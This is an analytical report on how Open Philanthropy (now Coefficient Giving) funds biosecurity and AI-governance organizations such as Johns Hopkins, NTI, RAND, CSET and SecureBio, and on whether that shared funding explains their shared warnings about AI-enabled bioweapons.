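# Shared philanthropic funding of AI-safety and biosecurity policy organizations

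## The funders, the organizations and the threat claim they share

Since the mid-2010s, one group of donors has funded policy work in both biosecurity and AI governance. Biosecurity is the effort to prevent, detect and respond to dangerous biological events, especially deliberate ones, and AI governance is the study and making of rules, standards and institutions for artificial intelligence. The largest donor is Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

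Many of the organizations that receive this money now warn that AI will make it easier to kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon. They argue that AI models and the companies that sell synthetic DNA therefore both need new safeguards. Critics can point to the shared funding, though defenders can reply that the funder and the organizations were watching the same technology and drew the same conclusion. Either point is hard to judge without knowing how the money moves and exactly what the organizations claim.

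### The donors and their grantmaker

Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter, and Moskovitz, who also co-founded the software company Asana, set up a foundation called Good Ventures in 2011. They intend to give away nearly all their wealth in their lifetimes, and Coefficient Giving (2025) put the total given so far at over $4 billion. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, a page from before the renaming, Good Ventures had no employees of its own and relied on Open Philanthropy's research and recommendations, which is unusual for a foundation of its size.

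That arrangement grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities based on evidence of their results. Their joint project, called GiveWell Labs and later Open Philanthropy, became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017).

Moskovitz and Tuna supply the money, and the grantmaker's staff choose where it goes. The legal payer is often a third party. Open Philanthropy typically sent its recommendations to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity; the donor gives money to the charity and then advises it on where to send it. Searching only Good Ventures' tax filings would therefore miss many of the grants.

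The current structure has more parts. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, the people who investigate grants work for a company, Coefficient Giving LLC, and most researchers work for a separate nonprofit. Neither organization makes grants. Grants come from a public charity, donor-advised funds, Good Ventures, or an "action fund" in the US tax category for social welfare organizations. Tuna chairs the boards of both the company and the research nonprofit, and Moskovitz sits on both.

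The new name came with a plan to serve more donors, and former programme areas became funds that outsiders can pay into. In 2025 the organization directed over $1 billion, of which a little over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported at the time of the renaming that the outside money had gone mostly to global health, so Moskovitz and Tuna are probably still the main source of the organization's AI and biosecurity funding.

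### From first conversation to payment

Coefficient Giving's staff identify most grantees themselves and only occasionally invite open applications, according to its *Grantmaking Process*. An investigator who finds an organization promising has a first conversation with it and writes a short case for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator spends one to three months examining what the applicant wants to do, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and how it would use a larger or smaller sum. The investigator then writes a longer report, which managers use to decide on the grant. Managers sometimes ask for substantial changes to the proposal at this stage, such as a narrower focus or an extra hire.

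After that, the entity that will pay the grant runs its own legal checks and makes the formal decision. Over 99.5% of the grants that the funder's managers conditionally approved were paid, so the funder's staff effectively decide which grants are made.

The funder supervises grantees lightly after approval. By default it asks for no written reports, though investigators commonly check in every six months. A grantee that wants another round of funding faces a new investigation. Any pressure on grantees probably comes from that investigation and from the revisions before approval, since the contract contains little that would dictate a conclusion.

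According to Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, its investigators are "often closely tied to the community of other funders and grantees". They must therefore disclose close friends, partners, former employers and mentors who might benefit from a grant, and the legal team can ask them to step aside.

Two kinds of award leave the recipient especially free. General support is money that an organization may spend on its mission as it chooses. A discretionary gift goes to an organization for its head to spend as he or she decides. RAND, a large American research organization, has received gifts of this second kind. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* is the record of one, which RAND's president, Jason Matheny, divided among a technology policy training programme, a graduate school, a China research centre and a research fund. (Confusingly,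 Coefficient Giving also uses "discretionary" for small grants that senior staff can recommend without the standard approval. There the discretion belongs to the funder's employee.)

Such awards fit Open Philanthropy's approach to risk. The funder has explained that it bets more on people than on particular projects, because it accepts many failures in exchange for a few large successes. A donor who gives general support has not commissioned any particular paper, but the grant helps pay for every paper the organization writes, and grant records will not identify those papers.

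### Why pandemics and AI share a heading

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose where giving does the most good. Some of its members prioritize preventing global catastrophes, arguing that a disaster that ended or crippled civilization would harm future generations as well as the living. The funder's staff reasoned in much the same way from the beginning.

*Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (Berger 2014) defined a global catastrophic risk as one "bad enough to change the very long-term trajectory of humanity". Alexander Berger, now the organization's chief executive, judged such risks by the three tests the organization applied to every cause: how much is at stake, how few others are paying for the work, and whether money can achieve anything. Catastrophic risks did well on the first two tests, with few donors funding work on them, but badly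 on the third because it was hard to tell whether a gift had helped.

Berger then used a short calculation to separate natural risks from human-made ones. Suppose humanity had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years. Its chance of surviving 300,000 years, roughly the age of the species, would have been 0.9 to the 30th power, or about 4%. Humanity did survive, so the natural risk is probably much lower than that. The argument doesn't apply to engineered pathogens or advanced AI, because neither has such a history, and from a donor's point of view this is what the two have in common.

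The pairing was still unsettled in 2014, when Berger ranked AI third, behind biosecurity and geoengineering (deliberate cooling of the planet), and expected to spend less on it. Holden Karnofsky, a colleague, added a note that he found AI considerably more promising. The staff were taking advice from a fairly narrow group and were open about it. Berger reported that most of the people who compared these risks with one another had links to effective altruism, "to which we have strong ties".

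A year later, Open Philanthropy (2015) ranked biosecurity first and put AI among the next priorities. Its staff had attended a conference that, in their view, showed that mainstream researchers took AI's dangers seriously. By early 2016, the funder had filled its biosecurity post and had Daniel Dewey working on AI on a trial basis, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*. It went on to run two programmes with separate staff and grants.

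They had an intellectual link from the start. Karnofsky's 2016 *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* described "misuse risks", in which AI might speed up the development of another enormously powerful technology that terrorists or authoritarians could then use. The passage does not mention biology, but it makes the later argument about AI and bioweapons in general form, more than six years before ChatGPT.

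Biosecurity researchers were making a similar case about stakes. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, from 2017, estimated that work to prevent human extinction by bioweapons might save a year of life for between ten cents and tens of dollars, if one counts the lives of people not yet born. The estimate is this low almost entirely because it counts those lives. Without them, the same spending would have to compete with vaccines and hospitals on the lives it saves now. The article compared its result with an earlier calculation about asteroid defence by Matheny, who later ran two of the funder's largest grantees.

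The two programmes remain separate funds, with a third for projects that serve both, according to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*. But Emily Oehlsen, the organization's president, now leads both AI and biosecurity, according to its *Emily Oehlsen*. In the organization's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), she wrote that this arrangement began 18 months earlier and described a faster process, in which a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator.

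### The main recipients

Seven organizations come up repeatedly. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in Baltimore, studies epidemics and biological weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington nonprofit that began by working on nuclear weapons, also runs a biosecurity programme. RAND advises the US government on many subjects, including AI and biology. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, opened in 2019 with an Open Philanthropy grant. Matheny was its first director. SecureBio, in Massachusetts, works on early warning of new pathogens and tests AI models on virology. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, in London, advises the British government on extreme risks from AI and biology. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical expertise in US government offices.

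Some of these organizations draw on both the AI and biosecurity programmes. Open Philanthropy listed general support for SecureBio under biosecurity. But it listed a grant for SecureBio to compare AI models with human virologists working as a team under AI, according to a copy of the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements*. Discretionary gifts to RAND also came from both programmes. Open Philanthropy recorded that Luke Muehlhauser, its head of AI governance grantmaking, recommended the 2025 gift, and that Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity, recommended another, which Matheny assigned to biosecurity work.

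CSET belongs on the AI side because Muehlhauser, in Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, classed CSET's launch grant as more than 90% AI governance. He added that Open Philanthropy would support useful work whether or not the grantee shared its interest in AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. If so, a grant is weak evidence that the recipient shared the funder's view.

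### Two claims about AI and biological weapons

Proponents argue that very few people can now make a dangerous biological agent, in large part because the rest lack the knowledge and skill, and that AI can supply some of both. Because some agents spread from person to person, they say, a single success could be enough for a catastrophe. In a 2026 call for proposals, Coefficient Giving wrote that AI "could lower barriers for bad actors pursuing novel biological weapons", and added that AI systems might one day use biotechnology in harmful ways themselves.

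This account, the AI-bio threat narrative, combines two claims that need different evidence. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, separated them.

One is that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could put existing capabilities within reach of more people. Unlike a search engine, a chatbot can combine many sources, adjust the explanation to a beginner and raise problems the beginner had not thought to ask about. Sandbrink's example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons in the 1990s. Its lead scientist, a trained virologist, may not have understood the difference between a toxin and the bacterium that produces it, which a chatbot could have explained. Sandbrink concedes that the cult failed for other reasons too.

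The other claim concerns biological design tools, Sandbrink's term for AI systems that learn from biological data and help design proteins or other biological agents. These tools would mainly help people who are already experts. They could increase the maximum possible harm, for instance by enabling a pathogen worse than any that nature is likely to produce. They could also evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, which look for resemblance to known dangerous sequences. In 2023 these tools could design only proteins with fairly simple functions. The field has grown quickly since then. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

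The worst case requires both a design tool that can produce something new and a chatbot that lets a non-expert use it. The two were never completely separate. Sandbrink expected that language models with extra biological training might become the best design tools. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five worrying cases of biological research with its Claude chatbot, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, pointed out that the users were scientists. The distinction still matters for policy, because a company can train its chatbot to refuse a question, while developers often publish design tools openly, so anyone can run and alter them. Sandbrink's preferred safeguard for both was mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, at the point where a computer design becomes physical.

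Sandbrink called the risks "still largely speculative" and asked for studies of uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available tools, such as internet search. If 20 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a chatbot and 18 of 100 complete it with a search engine, the uplift is two percentage points. Measuring uplift therefore requires a comparison group. Sandbrink objected that a well-known exercise, in which students used chatbots to gather information about potential pandemic pathogens, had no second group doing the same task with only the internet.

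The main dispute about novices is over laboratory skill. Sceptics stress "tacit knowledge", the know-how that people acquire by doing experiments and cannot easily write down. Sandbrink thought AI would help little with physical skills such as handling a pipette, and more with undocumented tricks that an expert could put into words. SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), they and their colleagues argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills.

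A 2025 experiment by the research group Active Site gave the sceptics some support, since chatbots did not uplift novices in a real laboratory. SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague, 2026) reports that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models were more accurate. That is a good reason not to assume the 2025 result still holds, but it doesn't show that novices with the newer models would succeed, because a novice can get better advice and still fail to complete the experiment.

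### What counts as overlap

Both organizations behind that reanalysis have received money from the same funder, but this alone does not explain the agreement. "Overlap" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

Sandbrink's paper illustrates the difference between shared funding, personal contact and intellectual influence. According to its acknowledgements, Open Philanthropy paid for Sandbrink's doctoral research, which establishes a common donor. Sandbrink also thanks Markus Anderljung for comments. Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, another grantee, so there was personal contact between the two fields. The acknowledgements don't show whether the two ever attended the same expert meeting. That would require a participant list, which would record only attendance. The footnotes of later policy papers could show whether they relied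 on Sandbrink's distinction, but a writer who never received a grant might cite the paper simply because the distinction is useful.

Occasionally people describe the borrowing. *Why we're launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship*, about a 2026 training programme, presented its reasoning as a synthesis of recent thinking, particularly by Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team and the network around it. More often the wording is just similar. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, by Yassif, Korol and Kane of NTI (2023), defined the worst biological events as ones that could threaten civilization's "long-term survival". This is close to Berger's language of 2014, but the resemblance alone cannot show whether one borrowed from the other or both borrowed from somebody else.

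It is also hard to tell why the funder and the grantees agree. Money may have changed the grantees' views (influence), it may have gone to people who already agreed (selection), or the funder and the grantees may have responded to the same facts (common cause). Some selection is almost certain, because grant investigators look for people whose work they already find promising. Dates can help test for influence. If an organization was warning about AI and bioweapons before its first grant, the grant did not give it the idea, though the money may have helped spread it.

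## How grants changed biosecurity organizations

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was 18 years old when Open Philanthropy first gave it money. It opened in 1998, joined the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) in 2003, and moved to Johns Hopkins shortly before its largest early grant. By then its staff had spent years on bioterrorism, engineered viruses and synthetic biology, so their concern that terrorists might misuse biotechnology did not come from Open Philanthropy. The grants changed how much attention the centre planned to give the very worst cases, and who paid for most of its work.

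### The field before 2016

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a New York funder of science, started a biosecurity programme in 2000, before the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001. The foundation says it spent $44.1 million over ten years. It funded the centre in Pittsburgh, bioterrorism training at Interpol, and a National Academies report on biological research that others might misuse. The foundation credits the programme with drawing so much attention to the subject that federal biodefence funding rose by more than 2,000% in a decade, though the attacks of 2001 probably explain more of that rise.

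One Sloan project helped lead to the screening of DNA orders, a policy that AI-bio advocates now support. Paula Olsiewski, who ran the programme, described the project in GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013) as an effort to stop people from ordering the DNA of dangerous viruses by mail. She said the US government later wrote guidance on tracking such sales, partly because of that work. The case for screening therefore predates both Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants and the current worry about chatbots.

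Sloan usually funds a subject for ten years and then moves on, and it closed the programme in 2010. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had also left the field by 2013. Olsiewski blamed politics for the shortage of money, saying that attention rises after an attack and fades when several years pass without another. Sloan's departure was not quite complete, since the director of the Center for Biosecurity of UPMC still thanked the foundation and UPMC in the centre's *2011 CHS Annual Report* (2011).

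Government money filled most of the gap. The UPMC Center for Health Security's *Annual Report 2015-2016* (2016) lists 15 funders and partners, seven of them US federal bodies. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid for biosecurity talks with Southeast Asian officials and for a study of safety rules in high-risk laboratories. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention paid for work on laboratory security in Togo and Benin. In their opening letter, the centre's leaders worried about Zika, gene editing and antibiotic resistance, and did not mention AI.

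Governments also chose some of the questions that the Center for Health Security studied. The US defence and homeland security departments and the British Home Office asked the centre to study how the industrial use of biology might affect national security, according to the centre's *2012 CHS Annual Report* (2012). The centre was already concerned about deliberate attacks in 2005, when it ran Atlantic Storm, an exercise in which former senior officials played heads of state responding to a terrorist attack with smallpox.

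SourceWatch's *Center for Civilian Biodefense Strategies*, a page on an activist wiki, records the charge that the centre exaggerated bioterrorism to win more federal money. The page is a weak source, but the accusation has the same form as the current one about philanthropic money, that an organization warns of a threat because somebody pays it to.

Open Philanthropy's staff learned part of what they knew about biosecurity from people they later funded. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity*, their early review of the field, was based mainly on conversations in 2013 with four people, including Olsiewski and Tom Inglesby, the centre's director. Researchers at the centre also supplied the estimate that the US government spent $5.6 billion on civilian biosecurity in 2012, with less than a tenth going to programmes devoted solely to biosecurity. The staff could find only one philanthropic programme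 dedicated to the subject, which had spent about $1.5 million in 2011.

In the review, the staff judged that natural pandemics were probably the largest current threat. They also predicted that people would need less training to produce dangerous pathogens as technology improved. They did not mention AI in making this prediction, but it is the central step of the later argument about AI. By December 2015, Open Philanthropy was recommending the centre to individual donors.

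### The $16 million grant of 2017

Open Philanthropy began funding the UPMC Center for Health Security in October 2016 with $2.7 million for a leadership programme with about 28 early-career fellows a year, according to Good Ventures' *UPMC Center for Health Security* (2016). Three months later it awarded the centre $16 million over three years, its largest biosecurity grant until then.

In *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017), Open Philanthropy explained in unusual detail why it funded the centre. It wanted to fill two gaps: hardly anyone in biosecurity was working specifically on global catastrophic risks, and few organizations did policy work independently of government. Jaime Yassif, its biosecurity programme officer, considered the centre one of the best in the world. The papers Open Philanthropy praised included a 2015 survey in which experts disagreed widely about how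 likely a bioterrorist attack was, so it was not rewarding only alarming conclusions.

The funder also acknowledged that the centre gave catastrophic risks a lower priority than the funder did. It listed this as a risk to the grant, because the centre might not choose the projects the funder preferred. But it was not very worried, since the centre was "open to receiving ongoing input from us" and the two would discuss which projects should come first.

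Open Philanthropy chose an organization it admired, but it knew that the two ranked the risks differently and expected to have some influence on how the centre ranked them. Selection alone therefore cannot explain a grant like this. Still, the money was mostly unrestricted, and the disagreement was about how important extreme pandemics are in general. A centre could move closer to the funder on that question without agreeing with it about AI.

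The grant of $16 million over three years came to $5.3 million a year, equal to the centre's entire previous annual budget. The funder expected the annual budget to grow to about $8 million, so its grant would supply roughly two thirds of the new total. If the $8 million also includes the leadership grant, worth about $0.9 million a year, the share is closer to 78%.

The budget was to rise by only $2.7 million a year, about half the value of the grant. About $1.5 million a year of the grant would replace income from projects that staff considered less important, so that they could give them up. Another $1.3 million would replace flexible money that UPMC had provided before the move. The rest would pay for new employees, including a communications director, and for the direct costs of projects. Income from all other sources would fall from $5.3 million to about $2.7 million.

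The centre planned to devote about a third of its total funding and staff time to catastrophic risks. That share of the funding was about $2.7 million, equal to the planned budget increase from $5.3 million to $8 million, so funding for the centre's other work would stay about the same. Open Philanthropy was content with that split because many defences against an extreme pandemic, such as disease surveillance and the distribution of medicines, are also useful in smaller outbreaks.

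The centre described broader aims, including improving laboratory safety and assessing how new technologies might reduce or worsen biological risks, according to NonProfit PRO's *JHU Center for Health Security Receives $16M Grant from Open Philanthropy Project*. These aims allowed for later work on AI but did not require it.

The centre's work visibly changed subject within months. In August 2017 Monica Schoch-Spana and colleagues at the centre published a working definition of "global catastrophic biological risks", meaning biological disasters too large for governments and the private sector to control even together. Yassif published an article on the subject in the same issue of the journal. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, later adopted the centre's definition in *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*. The definition probably came from the initiative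 that Open Philanthropy funded, and it is good evidence that the grant affected what the centre studied. It covers natural, accidental and deliberate events, so it does not favour any one explanation of where the danger comes from.

### Independence from whom?

Open Philanthropy argued that its money would make the centre more independent. Senior staff were spending much of their time raising money and managing government contracts, and the funder believed reliance on those contracts had limited what they could say. With private support, they could choose their own projects and make more candid recommendations.

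The funder's argument is persuasive about government money, since a think tank that depends on Pentagon contracts has an obvious reason not to annoy the Pentagon. But by the same reasoning, the centre would be less candid about the favourite ideas of a donor that supplies two thirds of its budget.

A contract usually pays for a specified piece of work, while this grant left most choices about individual projects to the centre. The grant also made the centre more vulnerable to one donor's decision. A centre with several government clients can lose one and carry on, but this one would have had to dismiss many of its staff if Open Philanthropy had not renewed the grant.

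Its dependence may have eased since then. The Center for Health Security's *Who We Are* lists Coefficient Giving first among its supporters, followed by others including the World Health Organization, the Gates and Rockefeller foundations and many of the same federal agencies as before. But the list gives no amounts, and it may include past supporters. The centre has also received $1,076,000 in general support from a donor advised by Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity fund, according to Longterm Wiki's *Sentinel Bio Grant*.

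### Later grants to Johns Hopkins and NTI

Former senator Sam Nunn and the media owner Ted Turner founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in 2001. By 2017 it had a strong reputation in arms control and had recently hired Elizabeth Cameron from the White House National Security Council to lead its biosecurity work. Open Philanthropy gave NTI $6 million in October 2017, largely because it had confidence in Cameron.

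Open Philanthropy knew that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), too, did not fully share its priorities. In *Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2017), Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected only a "moderate level of engagement" with the idea of global catastrophic risk. Before the award, Yassif commented on NTI's budget and its plans for projects on biosecurity in China, international norms for research that others could misuse, and disease surveillance. NTI had less freedom than Johns Hopkins because its budget reserved only $750,000, an eighth of the total, for ideas that might come up later.

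NTI announced that the $6 million grant would help it expand its biosecurity work significantly, and also mentioned $250,000 from the Gates Foundation. When a further $1.9 million came in November 2018, NTI said it aimed to counter "global catastrophic biological risks", and Yassif left Open Philanthropy to work on the projects. NTI had been expected to take a moderate interest in the concept, but within about a year it was using it in a headline.

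The table lists the main awards to both organizations, with amounts from the funder's grant pages.

| Recipient | Award date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Johns Hopkins | October 2016 | $2,744,000 | Leadership programme, three years |
| Johns Hopkins | January 2017 | $16,000,000 | General support and catastrophic-risk work, three years |
| Johns Hopkins | June 2018 | $127,600 | Fellowship linked to a synthetic biology meeting |
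| Johns Hopkins | September 2019 | $20,192,755 | Policy research, advocacy and leadership programme, three years |
| Johns Hopkins | 2022 | $3,908,161 | Doctoral programme, three years |
| Johns Hopkins | 2023 | $10,000,000 | Biosecurity and catastrophic pandemics, three years |
| Johns Hopkins | Two awards, the second in 2024 | $468,201 | Funding for early-career professionals |
| NTI | October 2017 | $6,000,000 | Biosecurity programme, three years |
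| NTI | November 2018 | $1,904,942 | Biological weapons treaty and international dialogues, three years |
| NTI | February 2020 | $8,000,000 | Biosecurity programme, three years |
| NTI | May 2020 | $500,000 | COVID-19 work |
| NTI | December 2021 | $1,250,000 | Catastrophic biological risks, two years |
| NTI | 2023 | $7,831,500 | DNA synthesis safeguards, weapons norms and field-building, three years |

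These awards total about $53.4 million for Johns Hopkins and $25.5 million for NTI. Both totals are minimums because they leave out a July 2018 award to NTI and a February 2020 award to Johns Hopkins. Open Philanthropy's database listed the February 2020 grant to NTI as $8 million, while Good Ventures' database listed it as $7,000,045. Both organizations noted that the amount had changed twice, so one figure may be out of date, or another entity may have paid the difference.

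Core support for Johns Hopkins rose from $5.3 million a year under the 2017 grant to $6.7 million under the next one, which Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2019) describes as also covering the leadership programme. The 2023 award reported by Open Philanthropy provided only $3.3 million a year, halving the annual rate at about the time that AI-enabled bioweapons became a prominent policy subject. This counts against any theory that growing payments bought the centre's concern about AI. It counts less strongly against a theory of subtle pressure, since an organization that has just lost half its core support has more reason to show that its work is relevant.

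The grants for students may have longer-lasting effects than the policy grants. Open Philanthropy funded scholarships for doctoral students planning careers related to biosecurity, as well as some of their final projects. These students will not all advocate the funder's views, but by paying for their training, the funder influences how many specialists there are and, to some extent, what they specialize in.

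On a rough comparison, NTI's biology work appears similarly dependent. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, an estimate that Open Philanthropy commissioned around the start of 2024, put NTI's spending on biology at about $4.8 million. If that was a typical year, the 2023 grant of $2.6 million a year would cover a little over half of this spending. NTI as a whole is much less dependent because it also raises money for nuclear work.

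Scientific American reported that the AI company OpenAI has since funded NTI to build an international system for sharing information about biological threats from AI. OpenAI named these threats much more explicitly than Open Philanthropy had in its grants to NTI.

### The wider field

Open Philanthropy also supported the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel of former officials and politicians previously known as the Blue Ribbon Study Panel. By January 2017, Open Philanthropy had recommended three grants to the panel, the third a $500,000 top-up for advocacy, according to Longterm Wiki's *Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense* (2017). General support in 2025 was $4.6 million.

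*How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* notes that the commission's most ambitious plan against catastrophic biological threats, the Apollo Program for Biodefense, came out around the time of a series of these grants. The grants may have influenced the plan, but the COVID-19 pandemic could be a simpler explanation, since the plan came out during it, when many people with no connection to the funder wanted ambitious plans.

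The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington security institute, received $6.53 million for biosecurity fellowships, policy work and general operations. According to Open Philanthropy, SecureBio's first grant was $1.4 million for research on advanced biotechnology. Open Philanthropy later added $4 million in general support and $3.43 million for SecureBio's system to detect new pathogens. Some recipients known mainly for AI policy, including RAND and CSET, also used the funder's money to work on biology.

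These grants are small compared with other biosecurity funding. The commissioned estimate put philanthropic spending on the field at about $1 billion a year, with the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation each giving roughly a third and funders connected with effective altruism giving about 4%. Most of the money went to vaccines, disease surveillance and research on how pathogens cause illness.

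By contrast, the estimate's author thought effective altruist funders probably supplied more than 80% of the philanthropic money for work aimed specifically at the worst biological disasters. The calculation is crude. The author guessed that no more than 5% of biosecurity philanthropy went to subjects such as bioterrorism, DNA screening and far-UVC (ultraviolet light that disinfects the air in occupied rooms). A reader noticed that 4% divided by 5% is 80%, and the author agreed with low confidence. The division assumes that effective altruist donors spent all their biosecurity money on those subjects.

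Even so, the author struggled to find work explicitly about AI and biology that such funders were not paying for. Founders Pledge also reported that other donors had withdrawn from biosecurity, and a former senior US policymaker told it that the work would not get funded without philanthropists. An organization that wanted to study extreme biological risks had few other places to apply. This concentration makes it easier for a funder to influence organizations, but it also means we would expect them to share a funder even if that funder never changed anyone's mind.

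### When AI enters the grant descriptions

Neither the NTI descriptions in the table nor the explanations of the three largest grants to Johns Hopkins mention AI. Open Philanthropy specified that its 2023 award to NTI was for work to "safeguard gene synthesis globally" and did not give AI as the reason. Such safeguards already had a history going back to Sloan.

The funder had long used the same argument about biotechnology. When it gave the National Academies $452,545 for a meeting on research with possible harmful uses, it warned that wider access to biotechnology "may lower the technical barriers to unleashing a pandemic", according to Longterm Wiki's *National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine*. Yassif investigated that grant, so it dates from before Yassif's 2018 move to NTI. About eight years later, the funder was giving nearly the same warning about AI, and many of its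 grantees had already accepted the underlying argument.

Some grants to biosecurity organizations were explicitly for AI work by March 2025. A grant from that month gave SecureBio $37,000 for its comparison of AI models with teams of virologists, according to Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio* (2025). Another grant, of $18,550, paid for an online dashboard comparing models on biological tests. The two grants make up less than 1% of the roughly $8.9 million in grants to SecureBio described here. That share is a poor measure of SecureBio's actual spending on AI, because it could also use its $4 million in general support for that work.

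The same problem affects any attempt to measure AI's share of the whole portfolio. Twenty-five recent grants listed in Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* total $34.4 million. None of their titles mentions AI, and only one grant, to the advocacy group Global Shield, came from the AI programme. About $9.5 million, more than a quarter, went to antiviral drugs, pathogen detection, air disinfection, protective equipment and emergency food. But about two thirds went to five organizations under broad headings such as general support, and they could use some of that money to study AI without the grant titles showing it.

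Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, the fund's current description, warns more directly that advances in biotechnology and AI could make future biological risks worse than natural diseases. Yet most of the grantee work it describes is physical or diplomatic, such as respirators for essential workers, machines that detect pathogens, disinfecting light, and rules on weapons and research. A respirator protects its wearer equally well whether or not an attacker used AI, so an organization that develops one is doing useful work even if AI doesn't increase the biological threat.

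In April 2026 the funder began to put AI first in its case for spending. In *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity projects*, cwbakerlee (2026) wrote that the team considered the problems increasingly urgent and wanted to "spend more and spend faster". The team expected to award over $100 million that year, compared with the total of a little over $260 million listed so far on the fund's page.

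The call covered four kinds of work: stopping transmission, technical safeguards, policy and advocacy, and building the field. AI dominated only the technical safeguards. The work on stopping transmission concerned masks, air filters and disinfectants. Much of the policy work concerned stockpiling protective equipment and the risk from mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognize. The funder now placed pathogen detection, far-UVC light and new medical treatments, which had been priorities earlier, outside its core interests.

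In its *Request for Proposals* (2026), Coefficient Giving asked for AI safeguards that could withstand determined attempts to bypass them, and for tests "credible enough to unambiguously prompt action if they trigger". Its suggestions included a "rule-in" test of whether AI models can help experts with new and dangerous pathogens. Such a test could establish that the danger exists, but a negative result would not prove that the models are safe.

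The funder's requests had become more specific since 2017, when it gave Johns Hopkins most of its budget and planned to discuss the projects afterwards. In 2026 it published examples of the studies, tools and campaigns it hoped to fund, including advocacy for enforceable rules on DNA screening. Some of the AI projects would test the funder's assumptions, such as a study of whether particular biological datasets limit dangerous models. Others would look for ways to detect or prevent AI misuse, on the assumption that it is a serious threat. A researcher who doubted that assumption could apply for money to improve air filters, but would find fewer suitable projects on the AI list.

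## How AI-governance money built think tanks that also study biology

Johns Hopkins and NTI worked on biological threats before Open Philanthropy funded them. Its AI programme paid to open CSET, the Georgetown think tank, in 2019. RAND is much older, but most of the money it has received from Open Philanthropy since 2023 also came from the AI programme. CSET and RAND now study biology as well as AI, and Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team has also funded both.

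### Why an AI programme funded general institutions

Luke Muehlhauser, who led the AI governance grants, explained them in late 2020 with a story about nuclear weapons. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on preventing the spread of its weapons. Ash Carter, one of the task force's authors, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar at a meeting that Carnegie's president had arranged, then stayed behind to help their staff draft a bill. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads. (Nunn later co-founded NTI.)

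Open Philanthropy offered this only as an example of how much technology policy can achieve, and said it was not suggesting that AI resembles loose nuclear weapons. The story also shows that a donor to a think tank can hope for an expert report that reaches the right senators at the right moment. A critic could describe the same events as two foundations helping get a law passed.

Carnegie and MacArthur knew which danger they wanted Congress to address, but Muehlhauser was unsure which AI policies he wanted. Tighter regulation might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He calculated how this kind of doubt lowers a grant's expected value. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If the grant also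 has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 20 units, and each unit costs $50,000.

The programme therefore preferred to fund research, training and better advice for governments, and paid for advocacy only where its staff had become fairly confident of the goal. A general think tank suits a donor who is unsure which policy is right, because good advice should be useful in any case. It can also take up subjects the donor's AI staff did not have in mind.

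### CSET and the $42 million

Open Philanthropy launched CSET with a grant of $55 million over five years. It believed that American security officials focused too much on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents or arms races, and it wanted them to have better-informed advisers. It named AI as CSET's initial focus. CSET's goals also allowed for "potentially other high-impact emerging technologies", but Open Philanthropy did not name biology as one of them.

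The funder worried that CSET might draw attention to AI and so bring about regulation too early, which it thought could be harmful. It was reassured because it believed CSET shared its caution. It also relied heavily on the founding director, Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency, and wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

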